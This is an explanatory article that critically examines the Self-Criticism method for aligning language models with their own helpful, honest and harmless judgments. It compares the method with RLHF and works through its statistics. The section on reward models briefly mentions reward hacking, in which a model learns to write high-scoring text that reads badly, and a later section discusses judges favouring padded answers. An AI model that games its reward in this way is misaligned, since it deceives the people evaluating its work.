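# Self-Criticism: training a language model on its own judgments of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

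## What Self-Criticism is and the problem it was meant to solve

Self-Criticism is a method for training a language model on its own judgments of which answers are good. Tan, Shi and colleagues introduced it in *Self-Criticism* (2023), a paper in the Industry Track of EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. The seven authors worked at INF Technology, a Shanghai company, and at three Chinese universities. The model writes two answers to an instruction and picks the one it judges more helpful, honest and harmless. It learns from those picks to improve a given answer, and a final round of training teaches it to give the better answer directly. The method uses no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning, both of which the standard method of the time relied on.

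Tan and colleagues' Self-Criticism method changes the model's weights. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, uses the same name for a family of techniques in which a model comments on its answer and revises it without any change to its weights, so the two are easy to confuse.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

The three standards come from researchers at the AI company Anthropic. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) calls an AI system "aligned" if it is helpful, honest and harmless, or HHH for short. The researchers chose these words partly because they are easy to remember, and added some notes on what each one means.

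A helpful assistant makes a clear, concise attempt at the task and asks for details it lacks. Ideally it also redirects badly conceived requests, for example by suggesting other approaches to someone who wants to build a website in assembly language. An honest assistant gives accurate information and expresses the right amount of doubt, so that claims it makes with 80% confidence are true 80% of the time. It must also be honest about its own abilities, and Askell and colleagues add that imitating a humble expert is not enough. A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory content, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts, and takes care where its advice could have serious consequences. Askell and colleagues concede that what counts as harm varies between people and cultures.

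These standards can conflict. If a user asks for help building a bomb to use on other people, instructions would be the most helpful answer for that user, but the harmless answer is a refusal. Askell and colleagues distinguish this kind of conflict, between one person's wishes and other people's safety, from conflicts that arise in dealing with a single person, as when a true remark will hurt someone's feelings. They think the second kind may be superficial, since hearing a painful truth can still be in the person's interest. The bomb case can't be resolved that way, so somebody has to decide whose interests count. The judge in Self-Criticism is asked a single question, which of two answers is "more helpful, honest, and harmless", so any weighing of one standard against another happens inside the model and isn't visible.

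### Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF

A language model that has only been pre-trained continues text rather than answering questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model released without further training. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar.

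Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest remedy. Developers collect instructions, each with a good answer, and train the model to reproduce the answers. For an instruction x and an answer y made up of tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁ to y_k, training adjusts the model's parameters θ so as to raise

log p_θ(y | x) = Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

the log-probability of the whole answer, built up token by token. Pre-training has the same objective. The difference is that here only the answer's tokens count, and the instruction serves as context.

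Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model one answer to copy. Its objective doesn't measure whether another answer would have been better or far worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds that comparison. The best-known early account is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors and worked in three stages.

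The first stage was SFT, on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations of the desired behaviour. In the second, contractors ranked different answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. A reward model is usually a language model with a small added layer that outputs a single number, the score of an answer. In the third stage, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts, which needed no human labels. The reward model scored these answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted the language model towards higher scores.

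The second stage rests on one short formula. Let y_w be the answer that the human rater preferred and y_l the one that lost, and let r(x, y) be the score that the reward model gives to answer y. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, write the loss, averaged over all comparisons, as

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Applied to the gap between the two scores, it gives the reward model's estimate of the probability that a rater would prefer y_w. The loss is small when that probability is high. If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls to about 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by two points and rises to about 2.13 if it trails by two. Training pushes the preferred answer's score up and the other's down, most strongly when the reward model ranks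 the two answers in the wrong order. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, because only the gap matters.

The reward model only approximates human opinion, so a language model trained to maximise its score can learn to produce high-scoring text that reads badly, a problem known as reward hacking. To prevent this, practitioners usually penalise the language model for how far its output probabilities drift from those of the SFT model. Lee and colleagues maximise (1 − β) times the reward minus β times that drift, with β set to 0.05. They measure the drift as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

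The recipe worked well enough to become the standard. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### The case for doing without a reward model

Tan and colleagues do not dispute that RLHF works, but they conclude that it is impractical in industrial settings, above all for "individual developers and small studios". A reward model needs a large set of human comparisons, which take many annotators to produce, and the resulting reward function may still be misaligned. The reward model also has to run alongside the language model during reinforcement learning. Fitting both into the memory of the available graphics processors is hard, especially when the training code spreads a model over several machines.

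A set-up like that of Lee and colleagues needs more than two models, because it also uses the original SFT model for the drift penalty and a value model to estimate how much reward to expect.

Tan and colleagues do not report how much memory or labour their method saves compared with an RLHF run of the same size, so the argument that it saves resources rests on general experience. Lambert supports that argument, writing that RLHF takes far more compute, data and time than simple instruction fine-tuning. But Lambert also notes that many papers after ChatGPT's release offered approximations to RLHF through limited instruction fine-tuning, and that later work repeatedly showed RLHF and related methods are hard to do without where performance matters most. Self-Criticism dates from that period and has much in common with those papers, since it trains only with SFT. RLHF has since become one part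 of a longer sequence of training stages.

Self-Criticism still begins with SFT on answers that people wrote, but it needs far less human labour to compare answers. It uses ten human-labelled pairs in place of a data set that, for InstructGPT, covered 33,000 prompts.

### The assumption that the model already knows

Tan and colleagues assume that pre-training has already given a language model a working understanding of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness (HHH), because the model has read a great deal of what people have written about them. The rest of the method depends on this assumption, since ten comparisons are too few to teach what HHH means. On this assumption, training only has to get the model to apply what it already understands to its own answers.

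Before 2023 there was already some evidence that language models learn something about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness (HHH) in pre-training. Askell and colleagues gave models with no HHH training a 4,600-word prompt made up of 14 fictional conversations with a well-behaved assistant. With the prompt, the models picked the better answer more often on a set of HHH test questions. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour. That tendency must have come mostly from pre-training.

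In the same experiments, the benefit grew with model size, up to 52 billion parameters, and the prompt made small models worse at ordinary tasks. These results suggest limits that matter for Self-Criticism, which its paper tested only on models of up to about 7 billion parameters.

Honesty is the harder case, and arguably the weakest point in the assumption, because human writing can show what an honest person sounds like but contains no record of what a particular model knows.

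Askell and colleagues had a related worry that a prompted model might imitate its training data in a way that seems honest, for instance by implying that it can book a flight. A judge with the same weights as the writer has the same gaps in its knowledge, so both may well miss a confident falsehood.

### Few-shot prompts and pseudo-labels

To draw out the model's supposed understanding, Tan and colleagues use a few-shot prompt, which contains a few solved examples from which the model infers the task. *The Prompt Report* gives a short one, "2+2: four", "4+5: nine", "8+0:", which a capable model completes with "eight". The technique became widely known through *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3 and typically used 10 to 100 examples per prompt. The examples do not change the model's weights. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes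 the process as a way to activate knowledge from pre-training, which is what Tan and colleagues need it to do.

However, few-shot prompts are sensitive to the choice and order of their examples, so with only ten examples, the selection matters a good deal. According to *The Prompt Report*, changing the order alone can move accuracy on some tasks from below 50% to above 90%, and an uneven mix of labels can bias the model towards the more common one.

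Prompted in this way, the model then labels a large number of answer pairs that no human has judged, and trains on its own verdicts as if they were correct. Such labels are called pseudo-labels, and the practice is much older than chatbots. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, studied it in image classification, where only a few images have labels. The network predicts labels for the rest and learns from its predictions. Training on a wrong prediction makes the network more confident in it and harder to correct, which the paper calls confirmation bias. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, plain pseudo-labelling with 4,000 true labels gave an error of 11.4%. Blending pairs of images and their labels during training reduced the error to 7.2%. With only 500 true labels, blending was not enough, and Arazo and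 colleagues also had to guarantee a minimum number of truly labelled images in every batch.

Tan and colleagues cite this paper in support of their method. They do not take up its warning.

Language models show the same tendency. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had a 1.7-billion-parameter model answer 3,000 questions, fine-tuned it on its answers, and repeated the cycle for five rounds. Accuracy on a separate test barely changed, from 0.573 to 0.567, while the model grew steadily more confident. On the 20% of test items where it was most confident, accuracy fell from 0.867 to 0.800. Most of the added confidence came from training on each answer twice, and the rest from a sampling rule that discards unlikely words. The loop had no judge, so the result applies more directly to training on self-written answers than to training on self-made preferences.

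Other experiments went worse. In *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025), a small image-and-text model lost accuracy when trained repeatedly on its own consensus answers, possibly because the answers were so alike that they reinforced early mistakes. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) identifies wrong pseudo-labels as the main cause of collapse in reinforcement learning that relies on pseudo-labels.

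Yet self-made labels often work, and Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. They studied reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, using the majority answer among a model's own attempts as the label. The effect of wrong labels depended on whether the errors had a common direction. When they flipped up to 30% of the correct labels at random, the training update kept its direction, because random errors cancel over a large batch of prompts. When they flipped the same share by a rule that targeted the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, the update lost its original direction.

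Unlike mathematics problems, most HHH judgments have no right answer, so the finding applies to Self-Criticism only by analogy, but the analogy is still a reason for concern. A judge that favours longer answers, or whichever answer comes first, repeats the same mistake across instructions, and more data will not average it away. RLHF partly shares this problem. Wilson and colleagues found that a learned reward model, which favours certain kinds of answer on every prompt, also fell measurably short of true labels.

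## How the model learns to judge and rewrite its own answers

Self-Criticism trains one model in four rounds of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People wrote the answers for the first round. For the other three, the model generates its own training data by judging or rewriting answers.

Tan and colleagues started from Bloomz, a family of multilingual models that could already follow instructions, and trained on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Their instructions came from Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 instructions with answers. More than 5,000 employees of the software company Databricks wrote it in March and April 2023, according to the company's announcement, *Free Dolly* (2023). Tan and colleagues used half of the collection for the first round, 30% for the judging stage and 20% for testing.

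One of the paper's sample instructions, "How to bake the perfect flourless cheesecake?", illustrates the process. The paper includes three models' final answers to it but none of the intermediate training data, so one intermediate answer in this example is invented.

### Training the judge

The first round is ordinary SFT on about 7,500 instructions with human-written answers. It teaches the model what a good answer looks like, but it can't teach it much that it doesn't already know. In the paper's example, the model's reply to the cheesecake question after this round is fluent but wrong: "The most important thing is to use the right amount of flour."

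The SFT model then writes two answers to each of about 4,500 new instructions. The answers differ because the model picks its words partly at random. Suppose one is the flour answer and the other is this invented reply: "Beat cream cheese with sugar and eggs, pour it into a tin and bake until the centre barely wobbles." The judge has a clear choice here, but many real pairs will be harder to separate because both answers are equally good or share the same mistake.

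To choose between two answers, the model receives a short prompt with the instruction and both answers, labelled "Response A" and "Response B". The prompt continues "Please find the more helpful, honest, and harmless response" and ends with "The Better response is", which the model completes. The solved examples come from ten pairs that Tan and colleagues picked at random and had a human annotator label.

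The judge reads ten examples, each with two answers, along with the new pair. Tan and colleagues capped training sequences at 768 tokens but give no separate limit for judging. If the same cap applied, the ten examples and the new pair would have had about 70 tokens each, and the SFT model's cheesecake answer alone would fill most of that. Either the examples were very short or the judge had a longer limit.

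A second round of SFT trains the model on the judge's verdicts on all the pairs, used as pseudo-labels, to build the skill of judging into its weights. It isn't clear exactly what the model learns to output. The main text describes only appending the judge's results to the data, while the pseudocode in the appendix gives the whole winning answer as the target. If the target is the whole answer, most of the training would teach the model to copy text already in the prompt, and only a small part would teach it to choose between answers.

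This round risks confirmation bias. Each verdict counts fully, even when the judge was nearly undecided. Self-Criticism lacks two safeguards that Arazo and colleagues used in their image experiments. They used the network's probabilities as labels, which they found worked better than all-or-nothing choices. They also penalised the network for putting every image in the same class, the equivalent of a judge always answering "Response A".

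Arazo and colleagues note that pseudo-labels dominate the training loss when true labels are few, and Self-Criticism has roughly 450 pseudo-labels for every human one. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found that confirmation bias becomes more severe as labels get scarcer. It also found that the extent of the bias depends on how accurate the early pseudo-labels are, and in Self-Criticism those early labels depend on ten examples.

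### Learning to rewrite

The third round teaches the model to improve an answer. The trained judge picks a winner from each pair. The model then gets a prompt containing the instruction, the losing answer and a request to "generate a new response better than" that answer, with helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness in mind. The training target is the winning answer. In the cheesecake example, the model sees the flour answer and learns to produce the invented recipe.

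The judge only names a winner and the rewriting step produces only a new answer, so despite the method's name, neither prompt calls for a written critique. The data doesn't state that flour was the mistake, so the model has to infer this by comparing the two answers. It wrote those answers independently, so they also differ in many other ways, including length and style. The model could learn to ignore the first answer and write the sort of answer that tends to win.

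If the judge prefers the worse answer, the model learns to make answers worse. In the cheesecake example, it would learn to turn a usable recipe into one with flour. On a separate set of human-labelled pairs, the trained judge agreed with people about 80% of the time. At that rate, about one rewriting example in five would present the worse answer as the improvement.

For the final round, the model returns to the 7,500 instructions it started with. The rewriting prompt now contains an instruction and its human-written answer, and the model has to write a better one. In the distillation step, Tan and colleagues train the model to give the new answer in response to the instruction alone, so a user gets the improved answer without a first draft or a special prompt. Tan and colleagues could have repeated the whole cycle, but found one pass enough.

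Improving on people's answers is hard for a model with at most 7 billion parameters, and this one put flour in a flourless cheesecake. The human answers probably had some room for improvement, since Databricks kept its guidelines for contributors brief so that more of them would finish, and warns that this may have made the answers less consistent. But where a rewrite is worse than the human answer, the model is trained on the worse text.

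The paper prints these final answers to the cheesecake question:

- The SFT model stresses the right amount of flour, then the right amount of sugar, and gives no method.
- The RLHF model lists three ingredients, the first of them "a high quality flour", and bakes the mixture for about an hour.
- The Self-Criticism model gives eight numbered steps, with cream cheese, heavy cream, vanilla and sugar, and no flour.

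Only the Self-Criticism model produced a flourless recipe, as requested. But the recipe includes no eggs or quantities, so a cook would struggle to use it. One example is also weak evidence of how often the method helps, and this one tests accuracy and usefulness far more than harmlessness.

### How much human work remains

Self-Criticism needs ten human preference labels and about 7,500 answers that people wrote, so it would be misleading to call it a method without human labels. The 7,500 answers are more than half as many as the 13,000 demonstrations used to train InstructGPT.

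If the main text is right, the human-written answers are used twice, as targets in the first round and as the drafts that the model improves in the last. They are also unusually clean for this kind of training data, because Databricks told its contributors not to use generative AI. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not properly examined how the method performs with machine-generated instruction data, and that it might do worse. So there is no evidence that the method works without a sizeable set of good human answers.

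### Two descriptions of the method

Algorithm 1 in the appendix restates the procedure as pseudocode, but it differs from the main text on three points that affect what the model learns.

| | Main text | Algorithm 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the answer pairs | A separate set, 30% of Dolly | The same instructions as in the first round |
| Target of the rewriting step | The answer that the judge chose | A newly generated answer, with both earlier answers in the prompt |
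| Starting point of the last stage | An instruction with its existing answer | The instruction alone |

If the pairs come from the first-round instructions, the model has already trained on human answers to those instructions. Its two attempts may then stay close to the human answer and to each other, so the judge has fewer differences to compare. New instructions are also better practice for answering real users' questions.

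The choice of rewriting target matters more. In the main text, the target has at least won one comparison. In Algorithm 1, the model writes a fresh answer that no judge looks at, and then trains on that answer with the same prompt. This should teach it very little. If a model samples answers y from its own distribution p and then trains to make them more likely, the average update at the start is

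Σ_y p(y | x) ∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ Σ_y p(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0,

where x is everything in the prompt and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights. The pushes towards different answers cancel out, because the probabilities always add up to one. Sampling rules that drop unlikely words break the balance, but they mostly make the model more confident in what it already prefers.

In the last stage, a model that starts from a human answer can keep what is good in it, so much of the human text may survive into the final training data. If the model starts from the instruction alone, it is trained entirely on its own answers. The update still doesn't average out to zero, because the model writes these answers with the rewriting prompt and is trained to give them without it, but it can learn only the difference that the prompt makes.

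The evidence in the paper favours the main text over Algorithm 1. Tan and colleagues report setting aside 30% of Dolly for the judging stage, which would be pointless if the pairs came from the first-round instructions. The printed rewriting prompt also has room for one earlier answer, whereas Algorithm 1 would need room for two in the rewriting step and none in the last stage. Still, anyone trying to reproduce the results would have to guess which version produced them.

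### Does the model maximise its own reward?

Tan and colleagues give their rewriting step a mathematical interpretation. They treat the judge as an implicit reward model r′ and describe the new answer y′ as the solution to

argmax_{y′} p(y′ | x) subject to r′(y′) > r′(y).

In words, the model gives its most probable answer among those that score higher than the old answer y. They then write the Lagrangian, a standard device that moves a constraint into the objective by attaching a weight λ to it:

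L(y′, λ) = −p(y′ | x) + λ(r′(y) − r′(y′)).

The expression to be minimized includes −r′(y′), so the paper concludes that the model "actually maximizes" r′ as it writes.

That doesn't follow. The constraint requires an improvement of any size, and once an answer clears the bar, a higher score earns nothing. Some invented numbers show this. Let the old answer score 2, and let the model have three possible new answers:

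| New answer | Probability | Score | Probability + λ × score wins when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly worse | 0.5 | 1.8 | λ is below about 0.08 |
| Better | 0.4 | 3 | λ is between about 0.08 and 0.3 |
| Best | 0.1 | 4 | λ is above 0.3 |

The only solution to the constrained problem is the "better" answer, the more probable of the two that score above 2. Minimising L for a fixed λ means maximising probability plus λ times score. This selects the "best" answer only if λ is above 0.3, and the constraint gives no reason to set λ that high.

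For this idea, Tan and colleagues cite *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018), which treats λ in the same way. Tessler and colleagues trained simulated robots to move while keeping the average torque on their motors below 25%. Their algorithm raises λ until the robot meets the limit. Their swimming robot ended at 24% torque with a reward of 72.7. With λ fixed at 100 instead, torque fell to 2.4%, but the reward fell to 11.7. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that λ tends to fall again when a policy satisfies its constraint.

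Self-Criticism has no λ to adjust. It doesn't have a numerical r′ either, because the judge only says which of two answers is better.

The equation has a more sympathetic reading. The model draws its two answers independently, so the answers that beat a given answer are a random sample of those the judge ranks above it. A model that learned this pattern perfectly would respond to any draft with an answer that beats it. The constraint would then hold, although the model would be sampling from the better answers instead of choosing the most probable one. The gain would also be modest, because even with a perfect judge, the better of two random answers is on average at the 67th percentile of what the model already writes.

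SFT doesn't enforce the pattern. It raises the probability of a few thousand target answers and never scores what the model writes afterwards, so a rewrite that makes an answer worse isn't penalised. The drafts also change, because the model practises on its own losing answers and then has to improve human answers, which may already be better than most of what it can produce.

A model trained on such pairs can still gain little from revising its answers. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on wrong answers to mathematics problems, each paired with a correct one. This is close to the rewriting step, with the advantage that the answers were accurately labelled as right or wrong. Before the training, accuracy fell from 52.6% on the model's first attempt to 41.4% on its second. Afterwards,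 it rose from 52.4% to 54.2%, because the second attempt corrected wrong answers on 5.4% of the problems but replaced right answers with wrong ones on 3.6%.

Most of the benefit came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. The fine-tuned model often left its first answer unchanged, and when Kumar and colleagues added pairs in which both answers were correct, the second attempt brought no gain. They also found that as training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of earlier answers but worse at correcting its own new ones.

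More encouragingly, *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on examples of error correction reduced models' "blind spot" for their own mistakes by 76%. However, those examples showed a model running into an error and then signalling a correction, which Self-Criticism's pairs don't show. SFT can clearly teach a model to correct itself more often, though any particular rewrite may still not be an improvement.

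### The missing final check

Tan and colleagues also describe the whole procedure as best-action imitation learning, a technique for learning from recorded behaviour without further trials. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *BAIL*, introduced it for simulated robots. For each recorded situation s, they add up the rewards that followed the robot's action, counting later rewards for less, and call the total G. A neural network learns V(s), an estimate of the highest total within reach from that situation. The method keeps an action only if

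G > x · V(s),

with x set so that a quarter of the data survives, and trains a new controller to copy the surviving actions. It beat four other methods on 20 of 22 data sets.

This works because the filter lets the controller copy only behaviour that led to good results. Tan and colleagues quote a version of the inequality, but Self-Criticism has no V and no threshold. The judge keeps one answer from every pair, even if both call for flour. In the last stage, every rewritten answer goes into the training data, whether or not it is better than the original.

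Checking the rewrites would have taken little compute, because the trained judge was already available and needed only one comparison for each of the 7,500 rewrites to throw out those that lost. *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) later built a method around this step. One model rewrites an answer and then compares the result with the previous version. If the new version wins, the model tries to improve it again, for up to ten rounds. Otherwise it keeps the old one. GPT-4 chose the results over those of rewriting without a judge 74% of the time. Without the judge, answers kept growing longer as the rewriting continued.

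Cayir and colleagues worked with models of up to 70 billion parameters, and a judge a tenth of that size would probably be less reliable. This kind of check also catches only errors the judge can recognise. A judge that missed the flour when comparing the first two answers would probably miss it again.

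## What the experiments found

Tan and colleagues compared Self-Criticism with SFT alone and with RLHF. They used Bloomz models with 560 million, 1.7 billion and 7.1 billion parameters, but reported RLHF results only for the largest. The test set had about 3,000 Dolly instructions. All systems generated answers with the same sampling settings and a 512-token limit.

### What the comparison can test

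Tan and colleagues trained Self-Criticism's judge on Dolly, the same kind of material as the test, but trained the RLHF baseline's reward model on three other datasets. One of these was hh-rlhf, Anthropic's large set of conversations in which a person chose the better of two replies. RLHF may therefore have started at a disadvantage.

The paper also gives no accuracy for the reward model and no settings for the reinforcement learning, so it is hard to judge how good the RLHF baseline was and how much a score close to it means. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, tested four reward models of about 7 billion parameters on a cleaned version of hh-rlhf. The best picked the preferred answer 78% of the time and the worst 46%, which is worse than guessing. When they used each one for RLHF, the least accurate one also produced the worst language model on all three test sets.

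Tan and colleagues did not train a version of Self-Criticism with a stage left out. Their model went through four rounds of training that used 80% of Dolly's instructions, while the SFT model went through one round that used 50%. Some of the Self-Criticism model's advantage could come from the extra training, and without a version that skips the judge, there is no way to tell how much the judge contributed.

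Dolly is also a poor test of harmlessness. Databricks' *dolly-v2-12b Model Card* lists ordinary tasks such as brainstorming, summarising and answering questions, and none of its categories covers harmful requests. The company adds that, to its knowledge, the data contains no obscenity. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that a search for sensitive phrases found 387 potentially safety-related records among Dolly's roughly 15,000. At that rate, a random sample of 200 would include about five. Phrase matching is crude, but *ClimateGPT* (2024), on a language model for climate questions, provides similar evidence. It reports that Dolly and a second data set contained only a few refusals of harmful prompts, too few to make the model safe.

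Self-Criticism doesn't report how often its model responded safely to sensitive prompts, so its results mostly concern helpfulness and, to a lesser extent, accuracy. A small set of such prompts would have helped. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), from which Tan and colleagues took their rating method, included 30 in its test. Its model responded safely to 80% of them, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

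### The main result

Five trained annotators rated answers as Excellent, Pass or Fail. An answer that was harmful or dishonest failed automatically. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, separately scored answers from 0 to 6, with 0 for anything harmful or dishonest and the other six grades for degrees of helpfulness. For the largest model, Tan and colleagues report:

| System | GPT-3.5 score | Rated Excellent | Rated Pass | Rated Fail |
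|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.56 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Self-Criticism | 3.87 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| RLHF | 3.93 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.05 |

The paper concludes that Self-Criticism performs on par with RLHF and is especially good at reducing failures. The three systems rank in the same order on every measure that matters, but the human evaluation samples are small. The paper mentions 200 rated answers but doesn't make clear whether that is per system or in total.

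Suppose it is 200 for each, all independent. The SFT model then failed 22 times and the Self-Criticism model 12 times. The usual test divides the difference between two proportions by its standard error,

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p)/n),

where n is the number of answers per system and p the average of the two proportions. Here z = 0.05 / 0.028 ≈ 1.8. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up about 7% of the time. That is suggestive, and just short of the conventional 5% threshold. If the 200 answers were shared among the three systems, z would be only about 1.0. If all three systems answered the same instructions, a paired comparison might be more sensitive, but it would need the individual ratings.

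The comparison with RLHF is weaker still. RLHF leads by 4 percentage points in Excellent answers, with a 95% margin of error of about 10 points, so the data are compatible with Self-Criticism being anywhere from 6 points better to 14 points worse. This doesn't show that the two are equal, because a small enough study will miss almost any difference. Showing equality requires choosing a gap small enough to ignore and ruling out anything larger. Ruling out a gap of 5 points would take about 760 answers per system, even if the observed gap were exactly zero, and the test set had enough instructions for that.

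Self-Criticism trails RLHF by 0.04 on Excellent answers and leads SFT by 0.05. These gaps are nearly the same size, so it is somewhat inconsistent to say that Self-Criticism "matches" RLHF but improves on SFT.

The annotators seem to have been unusually consistent. Tan and colleagues gave them some answers that others had already rated, to keep agreement above 90%. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people agreed 78–82% of the time, though they had the different task of choosing between two answers. A typical annotator in the Self-Criticism study completed about 30 ratings an hour, or one every two minutes. That is enough time to see whether an answer is clear and relevant, but not much to check whether it is true, so honesty probably got the least scrutiny.

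Readers can't calculate a margin of error for the GPT-3.5 scores because the paper gives neither their spread nor the number of answers. Zhou and colleagues reported confidence intervals with their own scores.

### Better answers or longer ones?

The summarisation results are a reason to be careful with the GPT-3.5 scores. Tan and colleagues had the three models summarise Reddit posts, with no extra training for the task, and compared their summaries with reference summaries using ROUGE, a measure of shared words. ROUGE-1 precision is the share of the model's words that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that the model included.

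| ROUGE-1 | SFT | Self-Criticism | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.188 | 0.151 | 0.184 |
| Recall | 0.277 | 0.375 | 0.294 |
| F1 (combined) | 0.198 | 0.204 | 0.207 |

Self-Criticism covers much more of the reference, but a smaller part of what it writes is relevant. This is what happens when summaries get longer. Both measures count the same matching words, so dividing one by the other gives an estimate of length:

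recall / precision = (matches / reference length) / (matches / output length) = output length / reference length.

The ratio of output length to reference length is about 1.5 for SFT, 1.6 for RLHF and 2.5 for Self-Criticism. For a 30-word reference, the SFT model would write about 44 words and the Self-Criticism model about 75, an increase of about 70%. This estimate is rough because the ratios are averages over many posts, but rounding can't explain an increase that large.

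Extra length is a fault in a summary. Tan and colleagues call Self-Criticism "significantly better" than SFT at summarization, but the F1 gain is about half a point on a scale of 100, and they report no significance test. ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, is better evidence. Precision rose from 0.039 to 0.043 and recall from 0.070 to 0.146, so the longer summaries contained more matching phrases, perhaps partly because they copied more of the post.

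If the model also writes longer answers to Dolly instructions, it would score higher on the GPT-3.5 scale. A clear and complete answer that lacks detail gets 3. An answer with additional information gets 4, even if some of its points are "somewhat repetitive". The top grade requires headings, bullet points or numbered lists. The average scores of 3.56 and 3.87 both fall between 3 and 4, so a model could make that gain by adding detail, without becoming more accurate or honest.

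GPT-3.5, the judge in these experiments, also tended to prefer padded answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested this by taking 23 answers that contained lists and adding to each a reworded copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 only 8.7%. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that some later models favour longer answers, while Claude slightly favours shorter ones and GPT-4o has almost no preference.

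Answer length can also bias human raters, which is why Lee and colleagues corrected their human ratings for it. Tan and colleagues report no answer lengths for Dolly, so it is unknown how much length affected their main result.

### How well the model judges

To test the model's judgments, Tan and colleagues switched from Dolly to hh-rlhf, which includes human choices for comparison. They put ten of its labelled pairs in the prompt, had the model label 10% of the remaining data, and trained the model on those pseudo-labels.

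The SFT model, guided only by the prompt, agreed with the human choice 77.8% of the time, and the Self-Criticism model agreed 79.7% of the time. The model could therefore judge almost as well before it trained on its own verdicts, which added about two points. This fits the idea that the model already has some grasp of what people prefer, and suggests that the pseudo-labelling stage does little. The paper doesn't report the number of test pairs. If each model judged a separate sample, it would take about 3,500 pairs to distinguish a gain of this size from chance.

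The RLHF-trained language model scored 79.0% when given the same judging prompt. This score doesn't measure the accuracy of the separate reward model, so Self-Criticism's narrow lead isn't evidence that its judge is better than a reward model trained on human labels.

All three figures are surprisingly high. A 7-billion-parameter Bloomz model with ten examples in its prompt apparently beat both the reward models that Lee and colleagues trained and PaLM 2 L, the largest Google model they prompted as a judge. They trained the reward models on human labels from the same source, with over 40,000 comparisons each for helpfulness and harmlessness. On held-out pairs, the reward models were right 76.0% of the time for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness. PaLM 2 L reached at most 69.1% and 72.1%.

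Problems with the labels make this harder to explain. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel hh-rlhf and found wrong labels, pairs too close to call and pairs of identical answers. Even after they removed the unreliable pairs, their best reward model, with 34 billion parameters, scored 80.2% on the mixed test set. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, found signs of more label noise in hh-rlhf than in some other preference data. They also cite human agreement rates of 73% and 76% on comparable tasks.

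A judge can agree with a person more often than two people agree with each other, but only up to a limit. If each rater independently picks the consensus answer with probability q, two raters agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so an agreement rate of 75% implies q ≈ 0.85. A judge that always picked the consensus answer would therefore match any one rater about 85% of the time. To match a rater 79.7% of the time, the Self-Criticism judge would have to pick the consensus answer in about 92% of pairs, which is possible but would be remarkable for a model of this size.

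The test pairs may have been easier. Lee and colleagues used only two of the subsets of hh-rlhf, and Tan and colleagues don't say which they used. The order of the answers could also explain the result. The data set stores each pair as "chosen" and "rejected". If the chosen answer always went into the prompt as Response A, a judge that tended to pick A would look accurate. Tan and colleagues don't mention shuffling or swapping the answers. There is no evidence that the order caused a problem, but it is the first thing to check when trying to reproduce the result.

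Even if the 80% figure is reliable, it measures agreement with Anthropic's raters, which is not quite the same as understanding helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the data set, found quality problems and a poorly worked-out idea of harmlessness. It also found that training on the data can make models too cautious, more so when discussing some demographic groups than others.

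### The alignment tax

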